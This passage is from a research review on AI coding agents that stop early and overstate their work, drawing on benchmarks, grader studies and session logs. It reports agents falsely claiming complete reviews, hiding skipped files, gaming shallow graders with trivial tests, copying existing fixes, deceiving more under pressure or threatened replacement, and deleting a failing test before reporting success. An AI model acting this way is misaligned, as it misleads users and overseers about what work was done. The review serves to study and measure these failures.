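Developers can also correct what an agent reports without changing the penalty for length. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a hint at the point where the model had made a mistake and used it to retrain only that turn. Cursor applied this method to the model's communication as well as its coding style. In principle, the same method could target one false sentence at the end of a run of several hundred tool calls, even though that sentence would barely affect a single score for the whole run.

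Another of Deng and colleagues' experiments suggests that penalising false claims directly can make a model reject more correct work. They deducted an extra 0.5 from its reward whenever the model accepted a wrong program. On hard problems, the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, but the share of correct programs that it accepted fell from 76.7% to 62.9%. The final version of Arbiter did not use the extra penalty. A coding agent trained this way might likewise become reluctant to say that it has finished, and keep its user waiting while it rechecks completed work.

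## What benchmarks and automatic graders reward

Companies also judge their agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. No user is waiting while a benchmark runs, so if its scores favour unfinished work, weak grading is enough to explain it. Impatience matters only if the designers also count time or cost. Benchmark scores don't change a model by themselves, but companies use them to choose between versions, as Cursor does before releasing a new Composer. Many graders used in training run tests the same way benchmarks do.

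### Pass or fail

In a typical coding benchmark, the agent receives a codebase and a description of a problem, then works until it stops or reaches a limit on time, steps or cost. The benchmark then runs tests the agent has not seen, and the run passes or fails. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released a recent example, FrontierCS 2, in December 2026. They deleted the key code from the repositories of 48 published papers and gave each agent five hours to write something better. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code, passed 28 of the tasks.

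If only the tests count, the agent's final report has no effect on its score. Suppose three agents attempt the same 100 tasks and the tests catch every gap. These numbers are invented:

| Agent | Finished | Admitted unfinished | Falsely claimed done | Pass-or-fail score | Score with half a point off per false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55 | 55 |
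| C | 55 | 0 | 45 | 55 | 32.5 |

Pass-or-fail scoring gives zero to both an honest "not finished" and a false "done", so B gets no credit for admitting its 45 failures and ties with C. A comes first despite making 40 false claims. The deduction moves B into first place, as would any deduction of more than an eighth of a point.

A deduction also changes what an agent should say when it is unsure. Suppose the agent earns one point for finished work that it reports as done, loses d points for falsely claiming to be done, and gets zero if it says the work is unfinished. If p is the chance that the work is complete, claiming to be done earns p − d(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than d/(1 + d). With no deduction, the agent should claim success however small the chance. With a deduction of half a point, it needs to be more than one-third sure, and with three points,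 more than three-quarters sure.

Such a deduction works only when the tests catch the gap in the work. Tests can also fail good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests from open-source projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change rather than every valid solution. An agent that had finished the job and said so would then lose points for an accurate report.

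### How much the tests miss

In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared automatic tests with a fuller review. Its *Research Update* describes 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the tests and passed them in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed one run for each of 15 tasks and judged that none of the code was ready to merge into the project without further work.

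Four of the 15 runs had passed the tests. The table shows how often each group had each kind of problem:

| Problem | Failed the tests (11 runs) | Passed the tests (4 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

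The missing tests and documentation resemble the four missing callers. METR had told the agent to implement each task fully, but the automatic score was the same whether or not it wrote tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each run that had passed. This is a rough estimate from very few runs, and both projects have unusually high standards. The comparison covered the agents' code and not their final reports, so it shows a weakness in the grading but doesn't measure how often agents made false claims.

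METR published a larger comparison the following year, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a project's code, and 47 human-written ones that their projects had already accepted. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human-written PRs, so METR scaled the agents' results to count 68% as a perfect score.

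After this adjustment, maintainers still rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Across the five models, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were about 24 percentage points lower than scores from the tests. Some of the rejected changes only had poor style, while others broke other code or failed to solve the problem.

These results are weaker evidence about early stopping than the size of the gap suggests. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, one of the most common omissions in 2025. The original human fixes averaged about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study, so agents had fewer parts to skip. The agents also had only one attempt, without the feedback a human contributor would normally get.

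The newest model in the 2026 comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old. METR's *Notes* list no later study of this kind through mid-November 2026, so the size of the gap for current models is unknown.

Other research on pull requests suggests that incomplete work remains a problem. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study by Wang and Yang, who found that projects rejected AI-written changes more often for incomplete implementation and inadequate testing. It also cites findings that projects merge most of Claude Code's changes, but nearly half only after a person has revised them. A merge is weak evidence of finished work because most AI-written pull requests receive no human review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on a manual inspection of 717 AI-written pull requests, also concludes that merge decisions alone are not enough to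 judge an agent.

### Grading more of the job

One response is to check more of what a maintainer would check. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition whose tasks come from the maintainers of 36 open-source projects. Each task has several "blockers", requirements that a maintainer would insist on before merging the code. An agent that fails even one gets zero. Otherwise, its score also depends on qualities such as readability, which a language model grades.

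To find weaknesses in the grading, each task's author acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with deliberately incomplete work, which directly tests how often the grader catches such work. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false passes than on SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark.

One task resembles the example of the twelve callers. The agent must write a function for printing warnings and use it everywhere the codebase prints one. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of each long warning but left the old method in place for the rest. The program's output was correct, but the maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the new function, so the run failed a blocker and scored zero. It would have received the same score if the agent had skipped half the warnings. Stricter grading can catch omissions that ordinary tests miss, but readers can't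 tell from a zero how much work was missing or whether the agent had admitted it.

FrontierCode also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they must fail. This catches tests that would pass whatever the agent did. A test that covers only one of the twelve callers would still be accepted, because it would fail before the agent updated that caller and pass afterwards.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks in October and put more emphasis on thoroughness. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, while SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. The gap between the two models grew from 4.6 to 21.6 percentage points. Cognition changed the range of tasks and the grading criteria at the same time, so the emphasis on thoroughness may not be why the gap grew. Even so, an agent's score on easier tasks was a poor guide to its score under more demanding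 grading.

### Guessing what the grader will check

Agents may also stop early because they expect shallow grading. *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* (Yuqian Fu, 2026) describes large coding agents that, during training and evaluation, reasoned about which tests the grader would probably run, wrote a couple of easy tests of their own, and ended the run as soon as those passed. With the twelve callers, such an agent might test one billing caller and report that it had finished once the test passed.

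Fu distinguishes this from reward hacking because the agent doesn't tamper with the tests or write code that recognises them. It does just enough to satisfy the grader it imagines, so monitoring that looks for cheating can miss this behaviour. Fu adds that the problem tends to get worse as models become larger and more capable.

Fu's observations are informal, but the analysis also draws on experiments by AI companies. In one Google DeepMind experiment, an agent had to write tests and then code that passed them. It learned to test only that an empty list produced an empty list, and then wrote a program that always returned an empty list. The program passed the agent's test but did very badly on the hidden tests.

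Research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, is closer to Fu's explanation. The researchers studied a model during reinforcement learning on coding tasks, without any safety training. As training went on, the model increasingly did what it predicted the grader would reward, even against the user's wishes, and its honesty came to depend more on that prediction.

Other figures Fu cites are less supportive. In another OpenAI training run, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, but the share stayed at zero on tests of ability, which are more like ordinary coding tasks. In a representative set of real conversations, GPT-5 believed it might be under evaluation about 10% of the time, and GPT-5.1 about 4%. Models therefore seem not to guess consciously about a grader very often in ordinary use. But training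 could turn a guess into a habit, so that the agent runs one easy test and stops without thinking about a grader.

Fu reports that two simple remedies help a lot. One is a forced loop, in which the harness sends the agent back to work when it tries to stop. The other is fine-tuning the model on better examples. Fu also recommends changing the reward and monitoring runs more closely.

An agent that isn't allowed to stop can use the extra time to do the task or, if the grader is weak, to find another way to pass. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes Cursor's audit of 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks come from bugs that people have already fixed. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had found the existing fix online or in the project's history instead of working it out. Blocking those sources lowered the model's score from 87.1%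 to 73.0%. Attempts to cheat became more common when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping.

### Why Cursor built its own benchmark

Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that Cursor's evaluation team noticed public benchmark scores no longer matched developers' reactions to new models. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives several reasons. Public benchmarks cover a narrow range of work, such as isolated bug fixes or abstract puzzles. Their instructions are unusually detailed, and their scores mostly ignore code quality, latency, cost and how the agent behaves towards the user. Models may also have seen the answers in training. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 for this last reason, describing the benchmark as increasingly contaminated in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

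Cursor takes the tasks in its private benchmark, CursorBench, from its own engineers' sessions. In March 2026, they differed from two public benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, in these ways:

| Median per task | CursorBench | Public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 181 | 7–10 |
| Length of the request, in characters | 390 | 1,185–3,055 |

Both differences matter for early stopping. A fix of seven to ten lines rarely has many similar parts that an agent could skip. A detailed request also specifies what to include, whereas one CursorBench task consists of an error trace and the word "fix", so the agent has to work out how much to do. Public benchmarks may therefore miss the tendency to stop early because they give agents few opportunities to do so.

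CursorBench has become harder since then. In March, Composer 2 scored 61.3%, close to GPT-5.4's 63.9%. Cursor reports that its successor, Composer 2.5, scored only 27.7% on the version in use in early November. Gemini 4 Neon had the best score on version 4.1 as of 1 December, at 65.4%. The tasks are private, so outsiders cannot check them, and Cursor sells one of the competing models. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that Composer 2.5 came third on several independent benchmarks but pulled ahead on CursorBench when every model used its default settings.

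### Leaderboards that count time or cost

As Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains, CursorBench reports the average cost, tokens and steps per task alongside each score. It also lists each reasoning effort setting separately, so it shows whether working longer pays. These are the lowest and highest settings for four models on Cursor's current leaderboard:

| Model | Lowest effort: score, cost, steps | Highest effort: score, cost, steps |
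|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 45.5%, $1.26, 26 | 65.4%, $10.67, 73 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 53.4%, $4.26, 34 | 61.3%, $48.11, 295 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.7%, $1.43, 32 | 58.1%, $11.88, 144 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 27.8%, $0.08, 27 | 48.4%, $1.14, 166 |

All 12 models on Cursor's leaderboard scored higher with every increase in effort. Since Cursor ranks them by score, the leaderboard rewards more work. This does not prove that the low-effort runs stopped early, because less thinking can also cause mistakes in work the agent completes.

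A ranking by value for money would instead put the quickest, least thorough setting well ahead, since Opus 5.5 gets about 30 points per dollar at low effort and 5 at maximum. Neither Cursor nor Cognition ranks models this way. Cognition plots FrontierCode scores against cost and highlights the models that no rival beats on both. A cheap model can be highlighted, but it doesn't outrank a better one just by costing less.

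Even a plot like this can make unfinished work look better when the tests are incomplete. If the tests cover only eight of the twelve callers, an agent that stops after handling those eight passes at a lower cost. It could also earn a higher reward under Composer 2's length penalty.

Average costs can also favour giving up on hard tasks, as a length penalty on failed runs does. Suppose an agent passes half of its tasks and every run costs $4. If it could recognise the tasks it would fail and quit each one after spending $1, its average cost would fall to $2.50 with no change in its score. Users would benefit too, as long as the agent told them it had given up.

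A time limit is closer to an impatient user, since it fails any run that takes too long. Cursor raised its limit between versions 4.0 and 4.1 of CursorBench. Eight models appear on both leaderboards, and the gap between each model's highest and lowest effort settings widened by 0.8 to 6.3 percentage points. This would be expected if the old limit had cut off some longer runs. However, Cursor also changed some tasks, and it warns that small differences may be due to chance.

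Cost and time limits are ambiguous evidence about users' patience. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says Cursor measures tokens, latency and cost to keep its model useful for interactive work, which suggests that users' patience was at least one consideration. But a benchmark's designers may also set a limit simply because they pay for every run. The public CursorBench leaderboard doesn't list run times, and which run looks longer can depend on whether you count steps or tokens. Gemini 4 Carbon took more steps at low effort than at high, 127 compared with 97, but used less than half as many tokens.

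Weak grading can reward unfinished work even without these limits. Arbiter, the program-checking model described earlier, cut back on its checks during a trial in which it had no length penalty and could earn most of its reward by guessing. Designers could isolate the effect of grading by extending the tests from eight callers to all twelve while keeping the time limit and prices fixed. If early stopping then disappeared from the successful runs, the gap in the tests would have been enough to reward it. If agents still stopped at eight and failed, the benchmark would no longer be rewarding early stopping, and the cause would have to be their earlier training or trouble finding the other four callers.

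Such a change might not work for long. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so graders have to improve with them. Using a language model to grade the agent's final report would add another weakness, since a confident report can mislead the model.

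## Controlled tests of whether agents report their work truthfully

Some experiments compare an agent's final report with what it did or how it left the work, which most coding benchmarks don't do. They test the fifth link in the chain, that agents stop early and overstate what they did. Researchers can also keep the task fixed and add a deadline or a reviewer to see whether false claims become more or less common.

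### Reviews of files the agent never opened

The most detailed of these tests is OverclaimBench, by Smyth and colleagues, which consists of five review jobs. Three involve code: a billing service with 100 files, a server configuration with 100 files, and a payments service with 221 files that is due for release. In another, the agent checks 240 mathematical proofs. In the last, it reads 519 documents from a software team's backlog and recommends what the team should do next. Each job ends with a one-page brief, and the agent is told to report how it scoped its review.

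Twelve models each attempted every job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code jobs, which left 1,140 runs. Eight proprietary models ran in their own companies' harnesses, and four models with downloadable weights ran in Claude Code.

The researchers used the transcript to determine which files an agent had opened. They counted a file as opened if at least one line found only in that file appeared in the output of the agent's tools. The file's name alone was not enough. Files opened by subagents, helpers to which the main agent hands part of the work, also counted. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the final report with the list of unopened files and classified the report as admitting the gap, leaving it out, or claiming a complete review. The researchers repeated this judgment eight times for every incomplete run, and all the verdicts agreed in 91% of cases.

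They also planted between one and four defects in each set of files, such as a fraud alarm that could no longer trigger a response. These were the results:

| What happened | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opened every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Agent admitted the gap | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Agent did not mention the gap | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Agent falsely claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

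In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. It misled the user in 80.4% of those runs, more often by making a false claim than by staying silent. Runs with a false claim missed defects about 1.8 times as often as runs that opened every file. This ratio pools the five jobs, so it may partly reflect differences in their difficulty. For example, runs that admitted a gap missed defects most often. Many of those runs involved proofs, whose defects were hard to spot, which helps explain the result.

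In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. In another, Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 payments files and wrote that it had read every one, "not a sample". Its review missed a defect in one of the 46 files it skipped. Agents claimed a complete review about as often when they had read less than a tenth of the material as when they had read almost all of it.

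Agents could mislead users just as much by not mentioning gaps in their work. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had not opened 85 of them. Opus 5 made 36 false claims in 100 runs and never left a gap unmentioned, while Grok-4.6 made only 8 false claims but left 54 gaps unmentioned. A test that counted only explicit claims would greatly understate how often Grok misled users.

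The benchmark probably undercounts false claims about careful reading, because it counts a file as opened if the agent has seen just one line. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol saw part of each of the 240 proofs and said it had read them all, but only 57% of their lines had appeared in its tool results. In a separate check, the researchers gave a model a single defective proof. In some runs, the model approved the proof and said it had checked it line by line, but its report restated the faulty step in corrected form.

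### No shortage of room and no request to hurry

Context limits cannot explain why the eight proprietary models left files unopened, because even the largest set, the proofs, took up only 76% of the smallest context window. Smyth and colleagues could not rule out context limits for the four models with downloadable weights.

None of the researchers' prompts asked for haste either. Every agent ran at high reasoning effort and decided for itself when to stop. Agents therefore make false claims even without an impatient user, which counts against the idea that they cut corners only when someone seems to be in a hurry. This doesn't settle whether impatience originally caused the habit. Training on impatient users' ratings could have produced it, but so could weak graders or a length penalty chosen to save money.

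Each harness adds its own instructions, so the tests may not have been fully neutral. Smyth and colleagues cite a user's report that Claude Code told Opus 5 not to call subagents unless the user asked for them. A hidden instruction to be brief, like the word limits Anthropic tried in April, could also have affected how much the agents read or disclosed.

Lack of ability is a weak explanation for the unopened files. In a second experiment with six of the models, the researchers required the use of subagents in 600 runs and prohibited it in another 600. Requiring subagents raised the share of runs in which agents opened every file from 43% to 67.5%, and the share of planted defects they reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. The models could evidently do more of the work when told how to divide it up.

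With delegation, the total number of misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183 because far fewer reviews were incomplete. Among the incomplete reviews, the share that misled the user rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that delegation made agents less honest.

Rewarding honesty on one kind of task may not make a model honest on others. OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Perhaps they learned to admit that a task was impossible, but not that they had skipped part of a tedious one.

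These rates do not describe ordinary use, because Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to make it hard for an agent to be thorough. They did this partly by trying the jobs out on Claude Opus, since simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. By comparison, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions.

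### False success in customer service and personal apps

An agent's claim can also be false because an action failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where the agent says the task is complete but the state of the system shows otherwise. This definition includes honest mistakes, which OverclaimBench excludes.

Advani first examined 9,876 recorded runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. The agents failed in 1,730 runs and claimed success in 616 of them, or 36% of failures and 6% of all runs. The share of failures in which the agent claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. Qwen often reasoned about why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

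Agents falsely claimed success in nearly half of their failures on the airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% on the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could independently check the state of a device. The theory of weak detection would predict this difference. However, telecom was the only domain with such a check, and a customer who reports that the phone still doesn't work also gives the agent better information. The agent may then make fewer false claims because it knows more, rather than because it is more likely to be caught.

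The second benchmark, AppWorld, gives agents tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music. Each agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database when it finishes, and tests check what it changed. In 75.8% of the failed runs with a status, the agent had written "success". The figure comes from 1,879 runs by GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all now old models. Advani left out 3,120 runs that ended without a status and two agent designs that always wrote "success" when they finished.

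Agents falsely claimed success in 88.2% of their failures at the lowest difficulty and 70.1% at the highest, the opposite of what we would expect if they made false claims because the work was hard. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made 23 calls to the apps on average, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure, which looks like early stopping. On the hardest tasks, however, the agents that falsely claimed success had made more calls, 51 compared with 34.

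These percentages are shares of failed runs, so they don't show that false claims were more common overall on easy tasks, where agents presumably failed less often. It's also possible that an agent that fails an easy task has missed a detail and believes it succeeded.

Advani then tested whether other language models could spot the false claims. This matters for training as well as monitoring, because companies also use models as graders. On tau2-bench, the best of five judges gave a false success a higher failure score than a real one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even giving a judge the full specification of the task did not help.

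Confident closing messages misled the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges rated runs that ended with words such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs that ended by admitting failure, regardless of what had happened. When Advani compared false successes with honest failures, the judges ranked the honest failure lower in 70 to 82% of pairs, although neither agent had done the job. A company that trained on these judges' scores would therefore reward the false report over the honest one, even if no user had complained about waiting.

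On AppWorld, the judges saw only the agents' calls to the apps and no closing message. They tended to treat longer, more complex sequences of calls as evidence of completion. A grader like this would reward false claims but not early stopping, because an agent that looked busy for longer would score better.

The judges were models such as GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, so newer models may do better. A much simpler program, trained on the wording of past runs, already outperformed these judges. When each could flag 10% of the tau2-bench runs for human review, the program caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%, though half of the program's flags were false alarms.

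### Progress reports and robot control

If training had taught agents to claim completion whenever possible, they should also do so midway through a task. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had customer-service agents end every message with a tag stating the task's stage, and compared each tag with the real state of the system.

GPT-5.5 and the older GPT-4.1 usually tagged the stage of their work correctly before they acted and after they had finished, but did so only 6 to 12% of the time in between. Most of these errors understated the agent's progress. Among the five models that were least accurate mid-task, 82 to 90% of the wrong tags at that point named a stage the agent had already passed, and only 10 to 18% claimed completion too early.

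Newer models made a different mistake. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra chose the correct tag 74 to 100% of the time during the work, but only 48 to 64% of the time once it was complete. Their wrong tags at the end all named an earlier stage, sometimes because the customer had not yet confirmed that the problem was solved. Like the agents that kept working after their code already passed the tests, these models were too cautious about treating the work as finished. This is evidence against a general tendency to claim completion too early, although a required tag is not the same as a final report.

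Agents falsely reported tasks as complete much more often when they could no longer do the remaining work. In scripted conversations with no deadline, Wang and colleagues took away a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The share of reports that falsely called the task complete rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was just as far along as before. The agent may have meant that its own part was complete. The researchers also made both changes together, so their separate effects are unclear.

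Robot control is a harder test of an agent's judgment, because the agent has to work out from camera images whether it succeeded. Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeActionBench*, asked agents to write code for a simulated two-armed robot, with 25 tasks such as stacking objects or passing them from one hand to the other. An agent ended an attempt by reporting success or failure, and a hidden program checked the result. These are the failed attempts for the two strongest models:

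| Final claim | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Opus 5 in the researchers' harness | Opus 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted failure | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Falsely claimed success | 3 (15.0%) | 13 (34.2%) | 11 (26.8%) |
| Made no claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Total failed attempts | 20 | 38 | 41 |

All the attempts without a claim had hit a limit on tool calls or on the robot's time, so the agent never got to make one. If we exclude these attempts, Opus falsely claimed success in about 48% of failed attempts in both harnesses, and Astra in 18%. Opus seems more honest in Claude Code only when they are included. Strict limits can therefore lower the measured rate of false claims by cutting agents off before they report.

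Lyu and colleagues gave every agent the same budget for a given task, so they did not test whether a tighter budget makes agents less truthful. Some of the false claims were probably perception errors. An agent can be wrong without having skipped any work if the camera view makes a slightly misplaced block look stacked.

### What developers measure themselves

Developers now test for false claims too, and publish some of the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, the cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". The Opus 5 card also says that the model can pass on subagents' claims to users without checking them. In the twelve-callers example, a subagent might falsely report that it had updated all the callers, and the main agent would mistakenly repeat the claim. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6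 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours that the company looks for in coding traffic.

Both companies have since released newer models. The companies' measurements show that they recognise false claims as a problem, so the behaviour is less likely to persist only because nobody has noticed it. But a single score for each model cannot show which part of its training caused the false claims.

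### Experiments on pressure and expected review

A decisive experiment would compare how often the same agent falsely claims to have finished the same task with and without a request to hurry. No such experiment has been found. In the closest experiments, researchers either combined time pressure with other kinds of pressure or measured something other than false reports.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepEval*, come closest. They wrote 1,532 pairs of tasks with the same facts, tools and budgets. One version of each pair was neutral, and the other added one of four conditions:

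- pressure, such as deadlines, penalties or high stakes
- an incentive, such as a better ranking
- an opportunity to deceive, because nobody would check part of the work
- a conflict between goals, such as honesty and pleasing the user

On the coding tasks, the average rate of deception across nine models was 9.7% in the neutral versions and 37.3% in the others. The rate rose for every model, including from 1.6% to 31.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 20.4% to 64.4% for Opus 5. Deception here included exploiting the tests and ignoring the specification, as well as false reports.

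The pressure category covers penalties as well as time limits, so it does not isolate the effect of haste. In one example, an editor warns the agent that missing a deadline will count as failure and may lead to its replacement. An agent that lies in response might be reacting to the threat rather than the deadline. Still, on a separate set of tasks that required agents to report what their tools had done, pressure raised deception the least of the four conditions in seven of the nine models, while incentives raised it the most in eight. If haste had a strong effect, we might expect pressure to rank higher.

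Xu and colleagues also found that when they added pressure, conflict and opportunity to tasks that already contained an incentive, Opus 5's deception rate fell from 58.7% to 19.3% and it refused more often. It may have recognised these prompts as attempts at manipulation. Results from dramatic prompts may therefore not apply to an ordinary request to be quick, which would be much less conspicuous.

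*SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) tested a different kind of pressure, forbidding the agent to stop. In one task, agents had to write a scientific report although the data they needed were missing. The standard instructions told them not to stop, ask questions or report failure. Without those instructions, agents made up data about as often, but the share of runs in which they did so without telling the reader fell from 20.6% to 3.2%.

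Harnesses that send an agent back to work whenever it tries to stop therefore need to let it report that it cannot finish. Otherwise, the agent could make false claims instead of honestly handing over partial work. User impatience is a poor explanation for the result, since agents that aren't allowed to stop can keep a user waiting longer.

Expecting review may also affect how agents behave. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) found that telling an agent a person would review its work cut cheating from 22 to 6 of 60 impossible tasks, but this measured cheating in the code, not false reports. The main outcome of the agent experiment in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) is also whether the agent cheated in its code.

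Xinya Du's *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026) tested the opposite message in one version of its prompt, which said that the agent's code would become training data for a new model and that no human would review it. The agent took more turns with this prompt than with the plain one, contrary to what we would expect if agents do less when nobody is going to check. On a bug-fixing task, the average rose from 4.8 to 5.7 turns across the three prompts, while the time stayed about the same and every run found the same fix.

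The statement about training data could have caused the extra turns, so comparing that prompt with the plain one does not isolate the effect of review. *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the study covered 855 sessions and also included a prompt in which a staff engineer would review every line and sign off by name. Comparing that prompt with the no-review version would be a cleaner test, but Du measured the agents' code and how long they worked, and did not count false claims.

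There is even less evidence on reasoning effort. Wang and colleagues compared models with different reasoning modes and found that changing the mode changed the kinds of errors in the models' progress reports but did not eliminate them. OverclaimBench used only high effort, so it does not show whether a lower setting, which saves the user time, would produce more false claims.

Researchers could adapt OverclaimBench to test the effect of haste by adding "I need this in five minutes" to half of the prompts and "take as long as you need" to the rest, while keeping the files, harness and reasoning effort the same. About 55% of the original runs misled the user. At that rate, 100 runs with each prompt would usually be enough to detect a change of about 20 percentage points, but a smaller effect would need many more. A second pair of prompts, one saying that someone will compare the report with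 the transcript and the other saying that no one will, could help separate the effect of haste from that of weak detection.

The researchers would need to measure misleading reports both as a share of all runs and as a share of incomplete runs, because the two shares can move in opposite directions, as they did when the agents had to use subagents. If hurried agents opened fewer files but admitted it, this would fit the earlier prediction that impatience by itself rewards honest partial work. If they made more false claims, being hurried would be at least one trigger for those claims. Whether impatience played a role in training would still be uncertain, because an agent could have learned how to respond to hurried users from human writing, without being rewarded for it.

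## Records of coding assistants in real use

Researchers choose the tasks in a controlled test, and in OverclaimBench they deliberately made them hard to do thoroughly. Logs of ordinary work show what agents report about tasks that developers needed done. The logs mainly provide evidence on whether agents stop early and overstate what they did (the fifth link in the chain), and some on whether users often can't tell (the second). They can't show whether impatient users, weak graders or lack of ability caused a false claim, because nobody varied those causes.

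### Where the logs come from

Most of these studies draw on one public collection from Stanford, which *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes. Developers install a program called Entire, which saves their sessions with Claude Code, Codex and other agents. It also records whether a person or an agent wrote each line that the developer commits (saves to the project's history). The first release, in April 2026, contained nearly 6,000 sessions. By September it had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects, with 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code.

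These developers chose to publish their logs, so they are early adopters working in the open. The most common type is what Baumann and colleagues call an "expert nitpicker", a user who has a stable goal and corrects the agent closely. Such users probably notice more gaps than the average user.

The collection may also miss many failures, since a session that a developer abandons may leave no log. A language model rated the success of each logged session from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. If a fifth of all sessions were abandoned without a log and each would have scored zero, the true average would be 58.6.

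### How often reports mislead

The lowest rates come from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which the AI research organisation Transluce published in August 2026. A language model searched 8,600 sessions for "overselling", which covers overconfident, misleading or false statements, such as declaring an incomplete task done. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of the sessions from Transluce's own use of agents. The rate of around 2% mentioned earlier applies only to SWE-chat.

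Overselling counted as severe only if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code straight to production. Transluce refined its instructions to the judging model mainly to avoid falsely labeling cases as severe, so it probably missed some severe cases. It also warns against comparing models on these data, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. The gap between the two collections could likewise reflect differences in tasks, users or models.

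In one SWE-chat session, the agent had to update a project's tests. It deleted a test that kept failing and mentioned the deletion in its reasoning. It then told the user "Integration Tests Converted", with a tick. The agent stopped early and falsely claimed to have finished, even though it knew about the gap.

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues used a much lower threshold, counting any claim about the agent's own work that its records contradicted or did not support. The absence of a test alone did not count against a claim. Of 435 reports, each from a different SWE-chat session, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one such claim, and 57 contained three or more.

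To find out what kinds of claims these were, they examined a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded:

| Kind of claim | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reports "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reports 14 pending to-do items when there are 10 |
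| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent presents an untested guess about silent audio as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent calls a new release healthy while the old one is still running |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit two categories. Claims that overstated completeness, as in the twelve-callers example, made up 32.4% of the total. In a similar case, classified as a misreported observation, an agent reported "7 locations updated" after adding a pop-up hint to a set of controls, but for one button it had imported the code for the hint without using it.

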